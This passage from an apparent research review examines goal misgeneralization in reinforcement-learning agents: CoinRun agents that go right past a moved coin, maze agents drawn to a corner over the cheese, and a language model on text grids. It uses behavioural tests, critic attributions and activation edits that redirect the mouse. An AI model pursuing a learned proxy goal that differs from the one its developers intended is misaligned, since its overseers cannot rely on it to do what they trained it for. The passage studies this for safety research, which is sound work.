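Later work has clarified how little ordinary behaviour can establish. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent that correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training and chooses whatever it expects to be best. The observer knows its utility $Y$, which lies between 0 and 1, but not how it thinks the world works elsewhere. Suppose a new environment fixes some variable at the value $z$. When the agent has no other information to go on, their theorem lets the observer rule out an option $d^*$ only if some alternative $d$ satisfies

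$$\mathbb{E}_{P_d}[Y \mid z]\,P_d(z) > \mathbb{E}_{P_{d^*}}[Y \mid z]\,P_{d^*}(z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

where $P_d(z)$ is how often $z$ occurred in training when the agent chose $d$. As $z$ becomes rarer, the left side approaches 0 and the right side approaches 1, so the observer can rule out nothing. A coin in the middle of the level never occurred in the original CoinRun training. An observer of CoinRun is in an even worse position than the theorem assumes, because the reward that the agent pursues is unknown too.

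Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. One of their reasons is that goals can be described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's goal could be the end wall or the furthest point to the right. This is a good objection to inferring a single goal from a score, but a weaker one to experiments such as opening the end wall, which can distinguish those two goals.

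*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct successor to the gridworld tests. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on performance.

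That comparison could miss a directional bias. If the goals lie in varied directions, a bias to the right helps on some grids and hurts on others, and reflecting the grids only swaps the two groups. The model's accuracy is better evidence. On grids without obstacles, every move was optimal, which a policy that always moved in one direction could not achieve with goals in varied places. In the densest mazes, only 67% of moves were optimal.

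The model also sometimes moved towards objects unrelated to its instructions. When the grid contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

To find out whether the model's mistaken moves reflected a missing goal or a faulty picture of the grid, the experimenters trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so judging by behaviour alone would have understated how consistently the model headed for the goal. It is less clear whether these internal maps drive the moves. In preliminary experiments, the experimenters altered the internal activity to match a grid where the agent or goal had been moved, and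 the model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once.

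## CoinRun with the coin moved and the end wall opened

In ordinary CoinRun levels, "move right" and "go to the right-hand end" lead to the same behavior, so telling them apart requires altered levels. Several groups moved the coin, and the group that discovered the failure also opened the wall at the end of the level.

### Moving the coin

Koch and colleagues tested their agent on levels it had never played, with the coin at a random but reachable place. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and an objective failure when it missed the coin and reached the end. The agent generally ignored the coin, though it sometimes ran into it by accident. These accidents count as successes because touching the coin ends the episode.

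The revised paper adds a baseline in which the coin is invisible. The game still contains the coin and still ends when the character touches it, but the image doesn't show it. Since the agent can't see the coin, this baseline measures how often it misses the coin when the coin can't influence its moves. The agent missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one. This gap hints that the agent was still slightly sensitive to the coin, since the two rates should otherwise match apart from chance.

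It is only a hint, partly because of how the group scored failures. The group counted an episode in which the agent dies beside the coin as a failure of capability, not as a miss. The miss rate would therefore also fall if a coin in an unfamiliar place disrupted the agent's jumps and got it killed more often, even though the agent would be reacting to the coin without pursuing it.

For the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues measured the reward instead. They used another training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. They placed the coin by choosing a horizontal position and dropping it until it landed on something solid. They repeated the training with ten random seeds and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes on levels held out of training. The agents that had trained with the coin at the end earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible,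 which suggests that they collected it only by accident.

An agent earns reward only by collecting coins, so reward measures pursuit better than the miss rate does. The two findings would be consistent if a visible coin changed how the first agent failed without making it succeed more often. They could also differ because they came from different agents.

The videos that accompany *Goal Misgeneralization* show the agent dodging monsters and obstacles on its way to the end, where the episode times out with no reward. This network could in principle have kept a record of a coin it had passed, so lack of memory is not enough to explain why such agents leave the coin behind.

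None of this separates a bias from a target, since both would lead the agent past the coin.

### A script that only goes right

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, asked how many coins an agent with no goal would collect. They trained an agent the same way as the original and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. For comparison, they wrote a script with only a directional bias, which ignores its surroundings and chooses at random among "right", "jump right" and "down right".

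The script got the coin in 55.50% of levels and the trained agent in 59.13%, a difference of 3.63 percentage points. An agent can get most of that 59% by running to the right, so the score is not good evidence of a partly learned interest in the coin. The difference is too large to be sampling noise if both scores come from 50,000 levels, which would give it a standard error of about 0.31 points. Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the trained agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

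They then looked at how the agent played. In one level, it had reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it while the coin was visible on the screen behind the agent. This is a small test of whether an agent turns back after overshooting a possible target, and this one didn't. The group had also retrained an agent to pursue the coin, using a reward function that their algorithm had inferred and a person had selected. That agent went back for the coin in the same situation, so nothing in the level prevented turning back. It got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The ordinary agent's score is only a little over a fifth of the way from the script's score to the retrained agent's.

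These results show that a policy with no target can get nearly the same score as the trained agent, as the directional bias explanation requires. They aren't evidence against the agent targeting the end wall, because an agent heading there would pass through much the same places and touch coins by accident about as often.

The script and the trained agent could also get similar scores while playing differently. The script can miss a coin by dying before it gets there, while an agent that survives most hazards is more likely to miss one by jumping over it. Cobbe and colleagues found that a network of similar design, trained on an unlimited supply of levels, collected the coin in 98% of new levels with the coin in its usual place at the far end. A script that ignores pits and monsters would presumably do much worse. Comparing how often the script and the trained agent reach the end would be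 more useful, but Armstrong and colleagues don't report this. Their percentages also can't be compared with those of Koch and colleagues because the two groups used different baselines, as a member of the original group confirmed.

### Whether CoinRun ever requires moving left

If getting past CoinRun's obstacles required moving left for a while, the trained agent's skill with them could be evidence that it has a navigational target, because a simple preference for moving right would fail there.

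Published descriptions suggest that CoinRun doesn't require the agent to travel left. According to *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning In Continuous State Spaces* (2021), an agent in any CoinRun level must move right and jump over obstacles until it reaches the coin. Some obstacles move towards the agent, but it needs only a few steps' warning to avoid them. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) describes agents that learned from 1,000 episodes of expert play in CoinRun, and suggests that moving left was one of the less frequent actions. So players do sometimes step left, perhaps to avoid a monster or prepare for a jump.

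Cobbe and colleagues also built a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered across larger levels. They note that an agent there must explore and sometimes backtrack, so they gave the network a memory. Their CoinRun network had no memory and still learned to play almost perfectly, as one would expect if an agent in CoinRun never has to go back to find another route.

Moving left in CoinRun therefore seems to be a matter of timing, since an agent can back away from a monster and then continue right. Dodging obstacles is not a forced detour, so it doesn't favour the goal reading. An experimenter would have to build a new kind of level to force a detour, for example one where the only way over a high wall starts from a ledge further to the left.

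### Opening the end wall

In an unaltered level, an agent stays beside the end wall whether it was heading for the wall or is still trying to go right. Koch and colleagues distinguished these two possibilities by letting the character pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept going right.

This result covers one agent, which did not stop or turn back in any of 114 cases. If the cases are independent, the true rate of stopping or turning back is below about 2.6%, with 95% confidence. This is the most direct evidence for a directional bias, though the agent could still be heading for a target such as "the furthest point to the right".

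Two features of the training weaken the result. The first is that the coin stood just in front of the wall, so the episode ended almost as soon as the agent arrived, and training never rewarded it for stopping there. A policy that had learned to approach the wall might run through the opening because it had never learned what to do on arrival.

The other is that the agent had never been past the end wall in training, so the wall was always to its right. Once the agent goes through the opening, the wall is to its left and soon leaves the screen, and the network has no memory of it. An image with a wall behind the character and open space ahead may also resemble the start of a level, where going right was correct. The agent's behavior well beyond the wall is therefore weak evidence. The steps just before and after it passes the wall are more informative, because the wall is still in view.

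Even so, the directional description has the advantage because it predicts all 114 cases without further assumptions. The idea that the agent was heading for the wall needs an extra assumption to explain why it never stopped there. Starting the agent beyond the wall would have been a more direct test, but none of the groups did this.

### Why the actor and the critic disagree

The actor moved the character through the opening in the end wall, but the critic assigned its highest value estimates to positions just in front of the wall. If the critic's estimates had determined the moves, the agent would have stayed there.

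The different jobs of the two outputs help to explain this. The critic has to predict the discounted future reward. For an agent that is certain to survive and is $k$ steps from the coin, the correct estimate, as a fraction of the reward, is

$$V = \gamma^k$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$, this is 0.82 at 200 steps from the coin, 0.95 at 50 steps and close to 1 beside it. The estimate should also rise as the agent passes hazards, because it becomes less likely to die before reaching the coin. A critic that didn't track the distance to the end would make poor predictions, and training would correct it. But an actor can earn full reward without tracking this distance, because the best action is usually "right" or "jump right" whether the coin is 200 steps away or 50.

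Any accurate predictor of reward would peak at the end of an ordinary level, so a peak there in the critic's estimates is not evidence of a target. The peak also remains when the coin is elsewhere, which is stronger evidence. Koch and colleagues examined the critic's estimates on 950 images, with and without a coin, and classified what the critic had learned as a location. The first report, by jbkjr and Langosco, had tracked the critic's estimate through one episode with the coin moved. The estimate may have responded to the coin, but it rose far more when the right-hand wall was about to come within reach. One episode is weak evidence, and a commenter asked whether jbkjr and Langosco had tried others.

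The actor, then, learned to go right and get past obstacles, while the critic learned to predict reward from the approach of the end wall, so "move right" describes only the actor. The critic contains the closest thing to a destination in this network, but it doesn't choose moves. If the agent were instead built to try out each move in a simulator and always take the one leading to the critic's highest estimate, the same critic would presumably keep it near the wall.

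### Attribution maps and Hilton's comments

An attribution map shows which parts of an image most affect a network's output. Koch and colleagues made such maps for the critic. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, they calculated how much the estimate $V$ would change with a small change in the pixel's value $x_{ijc}$, and averaged over the three colours $c$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c}\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_{ijc}}$$

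They then divided each map by its largest absolute value and blurred it. The end wall had large attributions in both the training levels and the altered ones, and the coin, the enemies and the buzzsaws occasionally did too. The signs of the attributions were hard to interpret, since a deadly buzzsaw sometimes seemed to raise the estimate, so the group relied only on the sizes. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat. Because each map has its own scale, readers can compare objects within one image but not the same object across two images.

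In an earlier attempt, jbkjr and Langosco used a CoinRun network from *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). The paper includes an interactive tool for exploring which objects the network detects and how they affect its value estimate and its moves. On ordinary levels, the tool showed the coin raising the value estimate, and one of the features it extracted clearly matched coins. On levels with the coin moved, the network ignored the coin, as their own agent had, and the tool generally no longer showed the coin raising the estimate. Coins now appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. jbkjr and Langosco called these results somewhat inconclusive.

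Jacob Hilton replied to the post with several technical cautions. The network had trained on the original CoinRun, but the altered levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, which lacks two gray squares in the top left corner of the image. Cobbe and colleagues had added them to show the character's horizontal and vertical speed. The network therefore lost its speed information at the same time as the coins moved, and either change could have affected the attributions.

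Hilton also noted that jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered levels both to select the most important features and to calculate how much each contributed to the estimate. The coin might still have contributed something, but too little for its feature to be selected. Hilton suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and then calculating their contributions on the altered ones. If the coin's contribution did turn out to be smaller, Hilton thought the early layers were probably detecting the coin less strongly and the later layers were probably giving it less weight.

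The last caution was that the example images showing what a feature responds to can mislead, because the tool picks the most extreme examples. Coins can appear in most of them even if the feature gives coins only a small weight. Hilton had seen something similar in *Understanding RL Vision*, where all the examples for one feature contained buzzsaws, although the feature often responded to platforms without them.

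These comments weaken the claim that the critic stopped valuing the coin once it was out of place. They don't affect the behavioral result.

### Whether the actor registers the coin

The attribution maps are about the critic, but Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied the policy in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun, moved the coin, and let the agent hand over to an expert agent, trained on the altered levels, whenever it was uncertain. Over 1,000 levels, the first agent was most often uncertain at the right-hand wall, and it rarely handed over when it met a coin in the middle of a level.

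Trinh and colleagues then trained two separate controllers to decide when the expert should take over, one using the raw image and the other using the activity of the first agent's second-to-last layer.

| Controller's input | Help requested with a coin present | Help requested with no coin present |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
| First agent's internal activity | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

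The controller given the raw image consistently called the expert when a coin appeared mid-level. The other controller tended to call the expert near ledges, regardless of where the coin was. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal activity doesn't represent the coin.

That conclusion is a little too strong. A sizable share of the coins lay on ledges, where calling for help worked well, so the controller would have gained little from using a faint coin signal even if there was one. Earlier layers could also detect the coin without passing the information on. Training a small network to read the coin's position from each layer would be a more direct test. Still, the result fits the replication by Shah and colleagues, whose agents collected about as many coins when they couldn't see them.

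Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may be uncertain at the wall because it realizes there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that training episodes ended there, so the agent had almost no practice standing beside the wall without a coin. Either way, its action probabilities changed when it reached the wall, so the actor's habit of going right depends at least partly on what it observes.

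## How the maze agents behave in mazes they have not seen

Nearly every route to the top-right corner of a large maze includes forced detours, which CoinRun lacks. How the maze agents handle these detours is therefore better evidence of a navigational target than anything in CoinRun.

### Why the mazes force detours

The game builds each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, as Langosco and colleagues note. The algorithm starts with a grid of separate rooms and considers the walls between neighbouring rooms in random order. It removes a wall if no route yet joins the rooms on either side, and otherwise leaves it. The finished maze is therefore connected but has no loops.

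*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (Betley, 2023) describes the pattern this leaves on the screen. If rows and columns are numbered from zero, a square whose row and column numbers are both even is always open, forming a room, and a square whose numbers are both odd is always wall. Every other square is either wall or corridor. A full-sized 25×25 maze therefore has 169 rooms, joined by 168 corridor squares out of a possible 312. The small worked maze from earlier, with its nine squares, would be a 5×5 maze in the game, because each of its squares is a room and each line between them is a corridor square.

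In the largest mazes, the corner is 24 squares to the right of the start and 24 squares above it. Every step left or down needs an extra step right or up to make up for it, so a route with $k$ such steps has length

$$48 + 2k$$

Any route longer than 48 steps includes moves against a top-right bias, and random walls seldom leave a route of exactly 48.

The corridor squares make these detours stronger evidence than the detour in the worked maze. Suppose the route runs left from one room to the next, and the mouse is halfway along, in a corridor where left and right are both open. With the probabilities used earlier, an obstacle-aware bias turns back to the right nine times in ten, while a target-seeking policy continues left nine times in ten. A move left from that square is therefore nine times as likely under the target-seeking policy. Adding the corridor squares to the worked maze raises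 the ratio for the whole route from 5.8 to about 52.

The policies differ even more in dead ends that run in the favoured direction. The table gives the average number of button presses each policy needs to back out of a straight dead end running to the right, starting from the closed end.

| Depth of the dead end | Blind bias | Obstacle-aware bias | Target-seeking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 squares | 220 | 20 | 2 |
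| 4 squares | 18,440 | 1,840 | 5 |

At the closed end, an agent with the blind bias presses "left" one time in 20, so it takes 20 presses on average to move one square. In the corridor, it is nine times as likely to move back towards the closed end as towards the exit. If it takes $T$ presses on average to get out of one square, it takes $20 + 9T$ to get out of the next square towards the exit, which gives 20, 200, 1,820 and 16,400 presses for successive squares. An agent with the obstacle-aware bias leaves the closed end at once, but it is also nine times as likely to move back in the corridor, and its times follow $10 + 9T$.

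The fixed-corner agent earned reward only by reaching the corner, and its training mazes were full of such dead ends. An agent following either bias in this simple form could not have reached the corner reliably. With a more elaborate bias, an agent could check several squares ahead and avoid passages that are visibly closed. But in a large maze it would have to check a long way ahead, and the further it checks, the more its rule resembles a search for a route.

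### Plots of the preferred move at every square

To find out what the 5×5 agent would do anywhere in a maze, Mini and colleagues put the mouse on every free square in turn and recorded the network's action probabilities. They then drew an arrow on each square $s$ with the components

$$x = \pi(\text{right} \mid s) - \pi(\text{left} \mid s), \qquad y = \pi(\text{up} \mid s) - \pi(\text{down} \mid s)$$

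For example, if the probabilities are 0.7 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.03 for up, 0.07 for down and 0.1 for staying put, the arrow points 0.6 to the right and 0.04 down. A short arrow is ambiguous because the mouse may be likely to stay put, or it may be equally likely to go left and right.

These plots also show what the mouse would do from any other starting position, because the network has no memory and behaves the same way whether the mouse started in a side passage or wandered into it.

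Each of the possible policies would produce a recognizable plot. A blind bias gives the same arrow on every square. An obstacle-aware bias gives arrows that point into any dead end running up or right, except on the last square, where the arrow points back out. A target-seeking policy gives arrows that lead out of every dead end that doesn't contain the target.

The published plots mostly look like a target-seeking policy. In one maze, the arrows lead to the top centre from everywhere except the squares right beside the cheese. Since the maze has no loops, the arrows must lead out of all the other dead ends, including those that run up or to the right. In another maze, the mouse heads for the top-right corner even from a square three steps from the cheese.

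The group chose its examples partly to show the agent competently pursuing both the cheese and the corner, so these examples may not be typical. It also did not report how often the arrows in side passages lead back to the main route.

A separate measurement averages over many mazes. For each square $s_t$, Mini and colleagues took the direct path from the start and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along it:

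$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t \mid \pi) = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

The values were higher for squares closer to the route between the bottom-left and top-right corners, so the agent tends to follow that route rather than the passages that branch off it. The values measure how directly the agent travels rather than how often it arrives. Even with a value of 0.9 on a 48-step route, the agent would complete the route without a slip only 0.6% of the time, but it can correct a slip and still arrive.

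### New routes in a familiar kind of maze

The test mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, so the agents faced new routes in a familiar kind of maze. Every maze had the start at the bottom left, an open top-right corner and no loops, and about half of its squares were fixed in advance as room or wall. Betley suspects that a network trained on more varied mazes might work differently internally.

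The lack of loops could matter a great deal, because a loop-free maze can be solved by repeatedly filling in dead ends, except those at the start and the destination, until a single path remains. If the maze has loops, this procedure leaves several paths and doesn't determine which to take. A network that had learned something similar would find the corner of any maze from this generator, and would count as target-seeking there, but it might fail to find it in another kind of maze.

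Side passages were also familiar from training. The mouse wanders at first, so training included plenty of experience of leaving dead ends before the network's policy settled.

Nobody seems to have built the looped mazes needed for a blocked-route test of either the fixed-corner agent or the 5×5 agent. Nobody seems to have walled off the corner to see where the mouse would go instead, either.

The closest experiment did the reverse. Turner, who supervised the study by Mini and colleagues, edited mazes to open a path to a square nearer the extreme top right. A colleague, Peli Grietzer, had noticed that the 5×5 agent goes to the top right more often when it can get closer to the corner, and Turner's plots show the same effect. If the mouse had only an obstacle-aware bias, the edit could change its choices only at squares next to the altered walls. If its choices also change further away, as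 a stronger attraction to the corner implies, the policy must be using information about distant parts of the maze. Turner illustrates the effect with examples but doesn't measure its size.

The closest evidence on mazes with loops comes from the agents of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Their 15×15 grids have randomly placed walls, so loops can occur, and the mouse's starting square varies from level to level. Agents trained almost entirely with the cheese in the top-left corner still scored well on reaching that corner when the cheese was elsewhere, so corner-seeking is not limited to loop-free mazes with a fixed start.

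The varied starts are a weaker test than they seem. Wherever the mouse starts, the top-left corner is above it, to its left, or both, so a bias towards the top left always points roughly the right way. Scattered walls also probably create fewer long dead ends than Kruskal's algorithm does, which would make the grids easier to solve with an obstacle-aware bias.

In the more recent *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested which of two objects their maze agents would choose, not whether the agents would seek a corner.

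### Mazes where the 5×5 agent stops short

The 5×5 agent doesn't always reach the corner when it ignores the cheese. The best-known failure is in the maze generated from seed 0 (a seed is the number that determines the layout). Away from the cheese, the arrows in this maze converge on a dead end on the right, well below the top-right 5×5 squares. Turner shows a similar failure in the maze from seed 22, and in some other mazes the agent heads for the top centre.

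It is unclear how common these failures are. The group came across several, while Betley writes that the mouse gets stuck in an unexpected part of the maze "very rarely", but neither gives a count. The group had expected to find one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and at first dismissed the other endpoints as exceptions. It later decided that the agent's goals were richer than those two.

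In seed 0, the mouse passes through much of the maze and settles in one particular dead end. This looks more like travel to a destination, though not the corner, than the effect of a directional bias alone. An obstacle-aware bias would trap the mouse in many dead ends along the way.

The 5×5 agent's training can partly explain these failures, because every training maze had cheese in the top-right region and the agent never had to decide where to stop in a maze with no cheese there. The failures are evidence that this agent does not have a target as exact as "the top-right square". They are weak evidence about the fixed-corner agent, whose reward in training was always on that square.

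### When the agent chooses the cheese

In a loop-free maze, the path to the cheese and the path to the corner start together and split at one square, called the decision square. A maze has no decision square if one destination lies on the way to the other. Mini and colleagues ran the 5×5 agent in 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, which left 5,239 mazes.

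The agent got the cheese in about 71% of these mazes, even when the corner lay another way, although it is known for ignoring the cheese. The remaining 29% includes runs that ended somewhere other than the corner, because the analysis recorded only whether the agent got the cheese and counted a run that ended in a dead end the same as one that ended in the corner.

The group then tried to predict the outcome from the layout of the maze. It used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. With $p$ as the probability that the mouse gets the cheese, the fitted equation was

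$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.355 - 1.405\,x_1 - 0.577\,x_2 - 0.516\,x_3$$

Here $x_1$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, $x_2$ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and $x_3$ is the straight-line distance between those two points. All three coefficients are negative, so the agent is less likely to get the cheese as any of these distances grows.

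The equation correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of the mazes not used to fit it. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%, so using the three distances eliminated more than a third of the errors.

The size of the intercept suggests that the group rescaled the distances so that zero was the average. If so, the agent gets the cheese about 79% of the time when all three distances are average, and about 49% of the time when the cheese is one standard deviation further from the corner. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the sizes of the coefficients, and give more weight to whether their signs stay the same across analyses.

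| Distance | Accuracy without it | Sign of its coefficient in 13 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 75.9% | Negative in all 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 81.9% | Negative in all 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 81.7% | Negative in 9, zero in 3, positive in 1 |

The 13 networks were trained with the cheese in a top-right region ranging from 3×3 to 15×15 squares, and they include the 5×5 agent. The group used only about 550 mazes for each network, so these coefficients are less certain than the main result.

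The distance from the cheese to the top-right corner is the most useful predictor of whether the agent gets the cheese. A member of Mini and colleagues' group posted heat maps of this relationship in a discussion of the forum post that first reported their results. The agent got the cheese every time when it was in the top-right 5×5 region, and less often when it was farther away, though the decline was not linear. Betley's tests with the cheese in the bottom-right corner fit this pattern. The agent found it in 40% of 1,000 15×15 mazes, and hardly ever in 25×25 mazes. Some of those successes may have been accidental, because the bottom-right corner sometimes lies on the way to the top-right one.

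The regression is incomplete evidence against a directional bias because none of the 11 features that the group tried records which way the path to the cheese leaves the decision square. Cheese near the top-right corner is more likely to lie above or to the right of that square, and even a mouse with only an obstacle-aware bias would find such cheese more often. Direction could therefore explain part of the effect of the distance to the corner.

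Moving the cheese within a single maze avoids this problem, since the walls stay the same. In each of 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and then put it on each free square in turn. The agent became more likely to take the direct path to a square when the cheese was there. An obstacle-aware bias can't produce this result, because its choices don't depend on the cheese. The 5×5 agent therefore responds to the cheese from a distance, though not consistently enough to reach it in every maze.

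### Path length and straight-line distance

A commenter on the forum post warned that the coefficients might be misleading because the features were strongly correlated, a problem called multicollinearity. When two features rise and fall together, it is hard to separate their effects with a regression, and one coefficient may be too large or even have the wrong sign.

The number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and the straight-line distance between them have a correlation of 0.886. The usual measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor:

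$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - R^2}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of a feature's variation that the other features predict. For these two distances it is about 4.65, just above the warning level of 4, so the uncertainty in each coefficient is about twice what it would be if the features were unrelated. For the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner it is only 1.05.

The group had started with six distances that were each useful alone. It fitted a regression with all six on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the three whose coefficients never changed sign. The paper's table for this regression lists a coefficient of +0.523 for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. This is probably a misprint for −0.523, because a positive value would contradict the claim that the sign never changed. The group also tried 200 random subsets of the features. According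 to the paper, none of the three signs changed there either, but according to the earlier forum discussion, the sign for the distance from the cheese to the corner changed a few times.

The evidence that path length matters is good. Besides the regression, Mini and colleagues edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, and the agent became far less likely to go for the cheese. An agent that moves partly at random has more chances to go astray on a longer walk, so it would get the cheese less often even if its tendency to head for it were unchanged. Mini and colleagues ruled out this explanation by measuring the probability of the first move towards the cheese, which doesn't depend on how many moves follow.

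The evidence that straight-line distance to the cheese has an effect of its own is much weaker. Leaving this feature out lowered the regression's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven mazes of the roughly 1,050 in the validation set. In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, leaving it out made no difference in some of the regressions. Editing mazes to change only this distance is difficult, and the group's few attempts gave mixed results. The paper's main text still concludes that visual closeness to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it, though the appendix is more cautious.

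### Whether a discounted goal could explain the choices

This small effect matters because it bears on what kind of goals the agent has. Suppose the agent attaches a fixed value $K$ to the cheese and $C$ to the corner, and discounts each by a factor $\gamma$ for every step it takes to get there. At a decision square that is $m$ steps from the cheese and $n$ steps from the corner, it should choose the cheese when

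$$K\gamma^m > C\gamma^n, \quad\text{or}\quad n - m > \frac{\log(C/K)}{\log(1/\gamma)}$$

Only the two path lengths appear in this condition. If the agent also responds to straight-line distance when the path lengths are the same, its goals can't be this simple.

The simple model does explain some of the agent's behavior. Each step along a side branch towards the cheese reduces $m$ and increases $n$, so the agent should go to the cheese when it is close to the cheese and to the corner when it is further away. Many of the plots show this pattern.

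It may also explain a result that was the opposite of what the group had expected. The first version of the regression had a fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right 5×5 region. Its coefficient was +1.326, so the agent apparently got the cheese more often when that region was further away. A commenter replied that a longer trip to the corner should make the cheese the better choice, as the condition above predicts. The group's later analysis treated the coefficient as a statistical artifact. Alone, neither this distance nor the number of steps from the decision square to the corner predicted the outcome better than always guessing "cheese". But both $m$ and $n$ tend to be larger in large mazes, so their opposite effects could cancel out when a regression includes only one of them.

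Two mazes are harder to explain with the simple model. In one, the mouse makes a detour of four squares to collect cheese on its way to the top right. In the other, the cheese is only two squares from the start, in the bottom-left part of the maze, and the mouse ignores it. The second piece of cheese is closer and the corner is farther away, so an agent with fixed values and discounting should want that piece more.

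The group proposed a rival model that could account for this. Each turn, the agent receives more value the closer it is to the corner, plus a constant amount if it shares a square with the cheese. It discounts future value and does not account for the episode ending when it reaches the cheese. Cheese close to the corner is attractive because the agent can stay there and receive the cheese's value along with most of the corner's. If it stayed with cheese near the start, it would give up nearly all the corner's value.

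This model explains the two best-supported findings, the effects of the number of steps to the cheese and of the cheese's distance from the corner. The group doubted that it would fit the data but thought it deserved a fair test, and did not report fitting it. Under this model, the straight-line distance from the mouse to the cheese should make no difference once the path length is known, so the statistical case against the model depends largely on the coefficient for straight-line distance, which is the least certain of the three.

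## What was found inside the maze network

The distances between mouse, cheese and corner predict much of what the 5×5 agent does, but they don't show how its network turns an image into a move. Experimenters can read every number the network computes and overwrite any of them partway through the calculation. If the agent has a target, some of these numbers should depend on where the target is, and changing those numbers should change where the mouse goes.

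### Channels that track the cheese

Each convolutional layer of the network computes a set of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, laid out like the image, so the activations at the top left of the grid correspond to the top left of the maze. The layer that Mini and colleagues studied, about halfway through the network, has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 in total.

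The group looked through these channels while moving the cheese around. In 11 of them, a patch of positive activations moved with it. Channel 55, which the group studied most closely, is positive where the cheese is and slightly negative almost everywhere else.

A pattern that follows the cheese could be a by-product that later layers don't use. To test this, Mini and colleagues used a method called resampling. They ran the network on two mazes with different walls, then ran it on the first maze again, this time replacing the activations of the 11 channels with those from the second maze and letting the remaining layers finish the calculation. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the network should behave as if the cheese had moved.

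Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the mouse's choices by tracking the cheese, but they must also carry other information, or the second figure would be zero. The 40% probably understates how much the network relies on the cheese's location, because the old and new locations sometimes lie in the same direction from the decision square. Other parts of the network may also still have registered the real cheese.

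A second measurement gave weaker results. The group averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese was somewhere else, but about 70% of their effect remained when it was in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is smaller than they would expect if the channels encoded only the location of the cheese. They add that the average can't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at important squares.

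### Redirecting the mouse

The group then tried to move the target by hand. They set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a strength they had tuned on one maze, and left the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

This is hard to explain with a directional bias. If the network had only a bias, editing it might make the mouse favour another direction, but it would not make the mouse find its way around walls to a chosen region. The later layers must be able to turn a marked location into a route, at least in part of the maze.

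To measure how well the edit worked, the group removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and again took the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path. In 13×13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. On a ten-step path, these values correspond to a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of walking the whole path without a wrong step, so editing all 11 channels about doubled the chance. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the group didn't find.

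The edits worked poorly for squares far from the path between the start and the top-right corner. One member of the group guessed, without measuring, that the edits could send the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time but to the bottom right only about 14%. The agent also tends to ignore real cheese far from the corner, so these failures are to be expected if the edits work by imitating cheese. Even for distant squares, the edits made the direct path more probable than in the unedited network.

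### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Another way to change the agent's behaviour is to alter all the activations at that layer together. Let $h(s)$ be the full list of 32,768 activations when the mouse is on square $s$, and let $s_0$ be the starting square. Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, subtracted one list from the other, and added a multiple $\alpha$ of the difference at every later step:

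$$h'(s) = h(s) + \alpha\left[h_{\text{cheese}}(s_0) - h_{\text{no cheese}}(s_0)\right]$$

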